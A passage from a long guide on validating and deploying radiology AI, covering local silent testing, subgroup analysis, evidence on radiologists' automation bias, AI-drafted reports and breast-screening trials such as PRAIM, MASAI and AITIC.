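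In Manchester, the silent run covered 13,802 consecutive X-rays from June and July 2024. Nobody checked which of those patients had cancer, and the team assumed that 1% did. The run could show how many X-rays the software would move up the list, but not how many cancers it would fail to move up. The team needed the separate set of known cancers for that. The assumed 1% made little difference to specificity, which stayed between 78.7% and 79.9% when the team varied the cancer rate from 0.5% to 2%.

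The group has to decide in advance what happens if the silent software finds something that the radiologist missed. In Stockholm, at least one product flagged eight bleeds that both radiologists had overlooked. That study used old scans, but in a live test a patient with a missed bleed might be at home and getting worse. A radiologist who isn't treating the patients could review the disagreements every day and contact the treating doctor about any real bleed.

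Overall agreement with radiologists is a poor measure of success. *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a thorough programme, with 10,000 past cases that two experts had read independently and a three-month pilot. The hospital moved to full deployment once agreement in the pilot exceeded 90%. If 10% of scans showed the target finding, software that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect radiologist on 90% of scans, and the figure would rise to 95% if only 5% showed it.

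### Analyse subgroups

Published studies seldom show whether a product with good overall results performs poorly in a particular group of patients. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of commercial products and found only 77 that gave both the number of patients and the results by sex, age or ethnicity.

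They also calculated how far sensitivity in one group can fall below the overall figure. Suppose 47% of diseased patients are women, and a product detects 84% of all diseased patients. If every missed patient were a woman, the product would miss 16 of every 47 diseased women, a sensitivity of 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of diseased patients, sensitivity could be zero. These are extreme cases, and nothing suggests that a real product behaves this way, but the overall figure alone can't rule them out.

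Measuring accuracy in a subgroup takes far more cases than most hospitals have. In the invented hospital, a tenth of the bleeds are in people who have had brain surgery, so a test with 60 bleeds would include about six from this group. If the software found all six, its true miss rate in the group could still be as high as 39%. (The 3/*n* shortcut would give 50%, because it is inaccurate for very small numbers.) To show 95% sensitivity in these patients, the hospital would need 60 of their bleeds, which would take three years of scans to collect. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity with reasonable precision in both sexes takes at least 139 men and 139 women with the disease. At 10% prevalence, finding that many would mean testing about 2,800 people.

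When a hospital checks many small groups, a product can appear to perform poorly in one of them by chance. If a product has 90% sensitivity in every patient group, and a hospital divides its 60 bleeds into ten groups of six, there is about a 70% chance that the product will miss two or more bleeds in at least one group. The hospital might then restrict the product for no good reason.

It makes sense to choose two or three subgroups before the test, based on the risk register, and to search the archive for extra cases of each. For a bleed detector, these might be patients with previous brain surgery and patients scanned on the oldest machine. If there still aren't enough cases, the group should record that the product is untested in those patients. It can then switch the product off for them or make sure their care never depends on its output. The ACR also advises practices to test a product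 made for adults on children's scans before using it on children.

### Run a limited trial and decide

If the product passes the silent test, a few radiologists can start using it on real patients. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends a limited trial of this kind between offline testing and full deployment, with attention to workflow and staff feedback. The invented hospital might give the alerts to four radiologists on weekday shifts for two months, while everyone else works as before. The hospital would do about 330 head CTs in that time if it scans evenly through the year, and fewer during those shifts, so the trial is too small to measure sensitivity again. It can show how long alerts take to clear, whether they interrupt more urgent work, and whether night staff have started to treat "no alert" as a normal result.

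The limited trial is also the first time people respond to the output. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that the first radiologist and Aidoc's product together would have found 96.0% of bleeds, up from 86.4% for the radiologist alone. They assumed that the radiologist would accept every correct alarm and dismiss every false one, so they describe the combined figure as an upper limit and expect worse results in practice.

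The governance group then compares the results with its criteria. A product that passes can go into general use for the patients and scanners on which the department tested it. If a product fails because of one type of scan, the department can exclude that type and check that the remaining cases are enough for a pass. If it fails because of too many false alarms, changing the cut-off may help, but Awais and Rehman caution that not every product allows this. Retraining the software almost always requires the manufacturer and a regulatory review.

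If a product misses too many bleeds in the local test, the hospital should not use it just because it has already paid for it. To avoid pressure to do so, the hospital can make the purchase conditional on passing the test and write the pass and fail criteria into the contract.

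## Test whether radiologists catch the AI's errors

Acceptance testing shows which errors the software makes, and most departments then rely on a radiologist to correct them. This lowers the risk only if the radiologist catches the AI's errors without rejecting its correct findings. In experiments, radiologists often fail to do one or the other, although how often depends heavily on the task and study design.

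### One hundred bleeds

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with brain bleeds, the AI misses ten bleeds, and a radiologist working alone also misses ten. If their errors are independent, the radiologist will miss a tenth of the bleeds the AI missed, which is one. If the radiologist also accepts all 90 of the AI's correct alarms, the two together miss one bleed instead of ten.

| | AI misses that the radiologist overlooks | Correct alarms that the radiologist dismisses | Bleeds missed |
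|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Radiologist relies too much on the lack of an alarm | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Radiologist also dismisses some correct alarms | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, the radiologist and the software together miss ten bleeds, as many as the radiologist would miss alone. The software hasn't improved the diagnosis, though it might still get some flagged patients seen sooner.

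Real errors are often not independent, because a faint bleed is hard for both software and people to see. In the Stockholm data from Järlevi and colleagues, the first radiologist missed 11% of the bleeds that Aidoc's product flagged, but 41% (seven of 17) of those the product missed. At that rate, a radiologist would overlook about four of the AI's ten misses in the invented group, even if the AI had no influence on the reading. Trainees may be even more likely to miss the same bleeds as the software. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 bleeds, and the AI flagged only six of them.

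Results from routine work in Moscow hospitals look much better. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* covers 1,101 bleeds. The AI missed 45, and radiologists reported all of them. The radiologists missed 12, all of which the AI had flagged. Radiologists reported four bleeds that weren't there, compared with 293 for the AI.

If the radiologists and the AI had made errors independently in Moscow, the expected number of bleeds missed by both would be about 0.5, so finding none isn't surprising. But the two experts who decided which patients had bleeds could see both the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, and they may have overlooked a bleed that appeared in neither. The 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed are also concerning. The AI correctly flagged all 12, but the radiologists could choose whether to look at its results, and in each case they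 either didn't look or disagreed.

### When the AI is wrong

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to: omission and commission. In an omission error, a person doesn't notice that the software has failed, for example when it doesn't flag a bleed. In a commission error, a person accepts a wrong output, such as a false alarm, despite evidence against it.

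The best-known experiment in radiology comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
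|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have rated fewer of them correctly anyway.

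In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a real product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. If radiologists behaved the same way with head CTs, they would find seven of the ten bleeds the AI missed if they worked alone, but only four if they used the AI.

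With the AI's marks on the screen, the same readers cleared more of the 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged, raising their specificity from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

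The order of the readings might be a simpler explanation for both changes. The reading with AI always came second, and if the readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Eye tracking gives some evidence that the AI made them search less, since they fixated on fewer points per second when reading the cancers it had missed. But the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47), and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than in real screening.

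A team led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan found a weaker effect. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the team secretly changed 30% of an AI's ratings by one category and showed the ratings to six breast radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings, or 36%.

A reader who agrees with a wrong AI result may have made the same mistake alone, so agreement isn't always automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) separates the two cases for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. The AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the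 AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a right answer to a wrong one, while 477 readings across the study changed from wrong to right.

Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), reports a rate of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form". The figures in mammography are much higher. The tasks and products differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. To measure how much harm the AI does, a department needs to count the answers that changed from right to wrong.

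Radiologists also seem to notice some of the AI's errors in practice. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which covers software for brain bleeds, includes a study that found the median reading time was 74 seconds longer when the AI raised a false alarm and 65 seconds longer when it missed a bleed. Radiologists might have stopped to work out why they disagreed with the software, or these scans might have been harder to read.

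### When radiologists don't use correct advice

The opposite problem is underusing correct advice. The most detailed evidence comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023 and since revised. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They used the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

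The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did use the AI's estimates, and the average gap between those and their own shrank by 18%. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

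Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

A perfect reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence the AI adds to what the reader already knows. A reader gives the AI too much weight if *b* is larger than *d*, and too little if *b* is smaller. The radiologists in the experiment had a *d* close to 1 and a smaller *b*, so they underused the AI. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

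An invented example shows how these two mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a result that is eight times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. Much of that result comes from the same shadow, so it should only double the odds.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's result | Final odds | Probability of disease |
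|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Counts the shadow twice | 1/4 × 8 = 2 | 67% |
| Counts it twice, but gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) | 1/4 × √8 = 0.71 | 41% |

In the last row, the two mistakes partly cancel out, but the estimate is still too high. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse.

Other experiments have found that AI helps. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions. By contrast, *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*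 found that a commercial AI product didn't make readers' scores more consistent.

These results don't necessarily contradict the chest X-ray experiment, because the products and tasks differ and the average change in accuracy depends on how often the AI is right in the test. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on images where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. At those rates, average accuracy improves if the AI is right on more than about 26% of images. A product can therefore raise average accuracy while leading readers into mistakes they wouldn't have made alone.

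Radiologists may treat an AI's opinion with more suspicion than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists received a first reading of each mammogram from either another radiologist or an AI. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They mostly corrected false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers. The second reader found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader, human or AI, had missed it. The software's manufacturer took part in the study.

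### Does experience protect against automation bias?

A department deciding whether to restrict the AI to senior radiologists, or to those who need the most help, would need to know who benefits from it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could be predicted, using data on 140 radiologists from the same project as Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict the benefit, and weaker radiologists didn't reliably gain more than stronger ones. The size of the AI's errors predicted the benefit better than these characteristics did.

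This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. Perhaps experience helps with some errors more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the AI.

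Experience seems to help less when the AI misses something. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, experts in the Dratsch experiment were as susceptible as everyone else when the suggestions wrongly downgraded a finding. The screening readers whose sensitivity fell to 39% had a median of 14 years' experience. Unlike a false mark, a missed cancer gives an expert nothing on the screen to question. It would therefore be unwise to assume that senior staff will catch the AI's misses.

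### Which remedies have evidence

The most commonly suggested remedy is to read the scan before looking at the AI's rating. When Pesapane's team tested this, radiologists changed a correct rating to a wrong one after seeing the AI's in 61 of 180 readings (34%), compared with the 36% who followed wrong advice when the AI came first. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they give little reason to think changing the order alone solves the problem.

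Reading first still has advantages. It creates a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI, and mock jurors were more forgiving of radiologists who had done so. It also allows a stricter rule, under which radiologists can add findings after seeing the AI but can't remove one just because the AI didn't mark it. In the invented group of 100 patients, the 90 bleeds that the radiologist finds alone would stay in the report, so the pair would miss at most ten. Some false findings would stay in too, and none of these experiments tested the rule.

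Evidence conflicts on whether explanations protect radiologists from the AI's errors. In the Milan experiment, heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, cut the share of readings affected by wrong advice to about 17–18% in both reading orders. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds, when the six radiologists were rereading the same 200 examinations. A randomised experiment described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* found that systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and that explanations didn't reverse the loss. The review also reports that heatmaps on chest X-rays can locate disease poorly. The randomised result deserves more weight, so a department shouldn't count heatmaps as a safeguard until it has tested them on its own readers.

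Dratsch's team suggests showing users the AI's confidence, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions (RSNA press release). Showing confidence may not help, because radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when it was uncertain. Another option is to hide uncertain results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduces the harm overall but increases missed cases. That makes it a poor choice for a bleed detector, since a missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm.

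Some randomised evidence supports telling readers whether an opinion came from a person or an AI. In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected 19.1% of the errors in the first reading when they were told its source, compared with 13.6% when they were not. The study had only four second readers, but disclosing the source takes almost no effort. For example, a hospital could clearly label every AI mark so that it doesn't look like a colleague's annotation.

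Short training doesn't seem to be enough. Before the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists watched a video, saw the AI's accuracy figures, looked at 50 example patients with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. They still did poorly at combining its advice with their own judgment. Longer training with feedback on each reader's own mistakes might work better, but this experiment didn't compare kinds of training.

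A hospital could also keep radiologists alert by occasionally showing them an old scan that the AI got wrong, since real misses are rare. In the hypothetical hospital, the AI misses 20 bleeds a year, so each of ten radiologists would see about two. None of the experiments above tested whether inserting known errors improves vigilance. The test scans must never enter a real patient's record or delay an urgent reading, so it is safer to show them in a separate session, where the hospital can also measure how many errors the radiologists catch.

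Limiting reading speed has only indirect support. Geis and colleagues argue that fast reading makes omission errors more likely, and some of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues worried about relying on AI under time pressure or when checking normal examinations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, although the study may have had too few cases to detect a change, but it did seem to worsen the bias's effect on performance. A minimum reading time is a sensible precaution, but these studies don't show how long it should be.

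### AI-drafted reports

Drafted reports are harder for radiologists to check than the output of detection software. Detection software marks an image that the radiologist still has to interpret, whereas a draft already looks like a finished interpretation. The radiologist has to notice both what is wrong in the draft and what is missing from it.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose linking the statements in a report to evidence in the images, so a radiologist can click on a measurement and see where it came from. They acknowledge that a normal finding may have no object in the image to link to. This is a serious limitation, because a false "no haemorrhage" is one of the most dangerous errors a draft can contain. The automatic checks they propose would catch a report that places the same bleed on the left in one sentence and on the right in another, but they would miss a bleed if the report consistently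 described the brain as normal.

Fluent writing might also make automation bias worse, because it can sound more certain than the underlying analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The evidence on image-reading models is limited too. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that Flamingo-CXR, a specialist model for chest X-rays, produced clinically acceptable drafts under constrained conditions, and calls for rigorous evaluation. *The virtual reference radiologist* found that radiologists' accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3% across 240 readings when they had help from a general-purpose AI, but the increase could be due to chance. That experiment took place in 2023, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

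Manufacturers have published more encouraging results, including Harrison.ai's 49% cut in reporting time and the fall in major errors with Aidoc's drafts. To judge whether AI drafts are safe, a department also needs to know what share of their errors radiologists correct. As an invented example, suppose radiologists make a serious error in 12 of every 1,000 reports they write from scratch, while 50 of every 1,000 AI drafts contain a serious error, including omissions. If the radiologists add no errors of their own, they must correct at least 38 of the 50, or 76%, to do no worse than before. If they corrected only 39%, the share of AI-missed cancers that the English screening readers found, about 30 reports would still contain a serious error.

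Departments can use some of the time saved for better checking. If a report takes three minutes to write, a 49% reduction saves about 24 hours per 1,000 reports. Looking at the images for 30 seconds before opening each draft would take about eight of those hours. That might not be long enough for a complex CT scan, but the radiologist would at least form a first impression that the draft couldn't influence.

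The department can take old examinations with known diagnoses and put deliberate errors into some of the AI's draft reports, such as a missing "no", a wrong side or an omitted nodule. Radiologists then edit the drafts as they normally would, and the department counts how many errors remain. It should count omissions separately, because noticing that a sentence is missing is a different task from correcting a wrong one. The department should also time the editing, since catching every error may take as much time as the drafts save.

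### How to measure a department's own readers

Daily work provides too few errors for a timely test when each radiologist encounters only two AI misses a year, so the department needs to test radiologists on old scans. It can use the errors the AI made in its acceptance test and search the archive for more. The invented hospital might use 200 scans: 20 with bleeds that the AI missed, 40 with bleeds that it flagged, 20 false alarms and 120 normal scans that it correctly left unflagged.

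Each radiologist reads all 200 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart so that they forget the details. Half of the radiologists should start with the AI. Otherwise, practice or a change in caution between the rounds could look like an effect of the software, as may have happened in the English screening study. With ten radiologists, this makes 4,000 readings, or 200 hours at three minutes each. A smaller test would take less time, but if the department shortens it by leaving out normal scans, the AI will be wrong so often that the radiologists become suspicious of it.

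The table gives invented average results for the bleeds.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bleeds that the AI missed | 14 (70%) | 11 (55%) |
| 40 bleeds that the AI flagged | 35 (87.5%) | 39 (97.5%) |
| All 60 bleeds | 49 (82%) | 50 (83%) |

The AI makes almost no difference overall in the test because the test contains a far larger share of AI misses than the hospital normally sees. In a normal year, the hospital has 200 bleeds, of which the AI misses 20 and flags 180. If the percentages in the table held for those bleeds, the radiologists would find about 172 without the AI (14 + 157.5) and 187 with it (11 + 175.5). The AI would help them find 15 more bleeds a year, even though they would overlook three that they would have found alone. The department can do the same calculation for false alarms, to check that the AI doesn't also lead to many more unnecessary scans.

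If radiologists normally read first and look at the AI second, the department can collect better data from a single session. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting both harmful and helpful changes. The department can then distinguish an ordinary mistake, such as missing a bleed both before and after seeing the AI's result, from automation bias, such as finding the bleed and then removing the finding because there was no alert.

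The test can't rank individual radiologists reliably. If one of them finds 14 of the 20 bleeds that the AI missed, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Also, a radiologist who has bad luck on a set of scans without the AI will probably do better on the same scans the second time, whatever the AI contributes. Yu and colleagues found that when they ignored this effect, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain more from the AI. To find out who benefits, the department should identify the weaker radiologists on one set of scans and measure the AI's effect on another.

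The answers used to score radiologists also have to be reliable. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays. Scored against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The AI had learned from the same database, so a student who copied its mistakes could be marked correct for agreeing with a wrong label. Students aren't radiologists, but a hospital that scores its radiologists against its old reports could have the same problem.

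Radiologists might also behave differently because they know it's a test. The chest X-ray experiment is fairly reassuring here, because paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and they performed about as well as those who had originally reported the same patients. A harder problem is that the AI is wrong much more often in the test than in daily work. Radiologists who see an error every few scans may stay more alert than they would after months of correct results, so a good catch rate in the test could fall once they get used to the product.

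## Compare results where AI has replaced some human reading

A test on old scans shows how well a department's radiologists catch the AI's errors while they still read everything, but not whether they could safely read less. Most of the evidence on that question comes from breast screening and chest X-rays. The studies below start with arrangements that removed no human reading and end with ones that would leave whole groups of examinations unread by a human. The arrangements tested often differ from those regulators now permit.

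### AI that checks signed reports

AI can add a reading instead of replacing a human one. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit on 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported. The software compared its analysis of each image with the text of the signed report and flagged 5,289 X-rays (21%) where the two seemed to disagree. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed these and sent 47 to the hospitals. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47 as relevant misses: 25 lung nodules or masses, six collapsed lungs and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung.

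That is one confirmed miss in every 717 X-rays, and about 150 flags for each confirmed miss. The scheme is practical only because Oxipit's radiologist dismissed most flags in about three seconds each and spent less than five hours in total. Some false flags came from vague reports. A phrase such as "known extensive disease" names no particular finding, so the software had nothing to compare with its own findings.

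The true number of misses is probably higher than 35, because nobody re-read the 19,815 unflagged X-rays and someone who spends three seconds on a flag may dismiss a real nodule. The X-rays were old, so the study can't show whether any patient would have been better off. Still, this use of AI is low-risk, because a patient is no worse off than before if the software misses something, and a false flag wastes a few seconds of a radiologist's time without reaching the patient.

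### PRAIM: two readers, with AI support

Germany's PRAIM study also kept two human readers for every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites and analysed the results of 461,818. Before anyone read the mammograms, Vara's software tagged those it classified as clearly normal, about 57% of the total. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5% as a "safety net". If a radiologist using the software judged one of these unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change or keep the decision.

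Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net led radiologists to 204 of the cancers. The safety net works much like the rule suggested earlier, under which radiologists can add findings after seeing the AI's output but not remove them, so PRAIM provides some support for that rule from real screening.

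The main weakness is that the radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then read the rest in other software that had better tools for difficult cases. This put more cancers in the control group and made the AI group look worse than it was. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis and weight the data to correct for this. Before weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the correction. The correction looks reasonable, and several alternative analyses gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Bunk is the company's chief technology officer.

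It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never cause harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

Sweden's MASAI trial removed some human reading and randomly assigned women to two groups. In the AI group, software rated the risk of each mammogram. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which fits the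 reported 44% cut in reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI, with one or two readers | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
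| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group.

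Interval cancers were the main outcome because they include the cancers that screening overlooked. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arrangement "non-inferior" if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement narrowly met this criterion. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, as news reports claimed. It does show that using one reader with AI for most women is unlikely to be much worse than using two readers without it.

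The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because each extra cancer detected at screening raises sensitivity, even if it would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have come to light. Results from the next screening rounds should help to show how many belong to each group. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59), which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

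MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Every woman's mammogram still had at least one human reader. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI.

Another way to go from two readers to one is to use AI as the second reader for everyone. In an earlier study of this arrangement, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues. A much larger trial in England, EDITH, is now testing whether software can replace the human second reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). It launched in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer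 screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

### AITIC: no reader for low-risk mammograms

Spain's AITIC trial went further in replacing human reading. It included 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Under the AI strategy, examinations that the Transpara software scored from 1 to 7 out of 10 counted as normal without a human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

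Each woman's examination also went through standard double reading without AI, so the trial compared both strategies fairly on the same mammograms. But because no woman depended on the AI alone, the trial shows what screening without human readers would have found, not how a programme would work once people had stopped reading the mammograms.

| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
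| Examinations with no human reading | 19,917 | 0 |
| Human readings | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found significantly more cancers with 64% fewer readings, but recalls rose by about 15%, exceeding the 5% relative increase the researchers had allowed. Whether AI raises or lowers recalls seems to depend on how a programme sets it up. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by about 20% in a Danish programme, rose by 13% in a Spanish one and barely changed in MASAI and PRAIM.

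The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but missed 24 that standard reading found. Transpara had put 11 of those 24 in the unread group and sent the other 13 to radiologists, who didn't recall the women. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like figures are 24 and 54, which still favour the AI strategy.

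These totals combine two changes that a programme could make separately. Giving radiologists AI support on suspicious mammograms helps them find more cancers, while leaving low-risk mammograms unread misses some. If Córdoba had used AI support for the suspicious examinations and kept ordinary double reading for the rest, it would have found the 11 as well, or 239 cancers in total. Leaving examinations unread missed 11 of those 239 cancers (4.6%) and saved 39,834 readings, about 3,600 for each cancer missed. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal. At that speed, 3,600 readings take about 39 hours. A programme with enough radiologists might well decide that finding one more cancer is worth 39 hours of reading, while one with a long backlog might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

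The 11 cancers also give a false omission rate of about one in 1,800 unread examinations. The true rate must be at least that high, because the trial couldn't count interval cancers. But if both human readers would also have overlooked a cancer, removing them wouldn't be the reason it was missed. Ten of the 11 were already hard to see, as only one of the two standard readers had spotted each of them.

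Calculations on existing data also provide evidence about unread mammograms. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal by the software. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. But the tag may have made radiologists less careful. Half of their readings of tagged examinations took 16 seconds or less. In the control group, where they didn't use the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software rated normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their cases, but more attentive readers might have found more than 20.

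*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a retrospective analysis of 30,724 Norwegian examinations. Sending radiologists only the examinations the AI rated high risk would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

### What Vara's certificate permits

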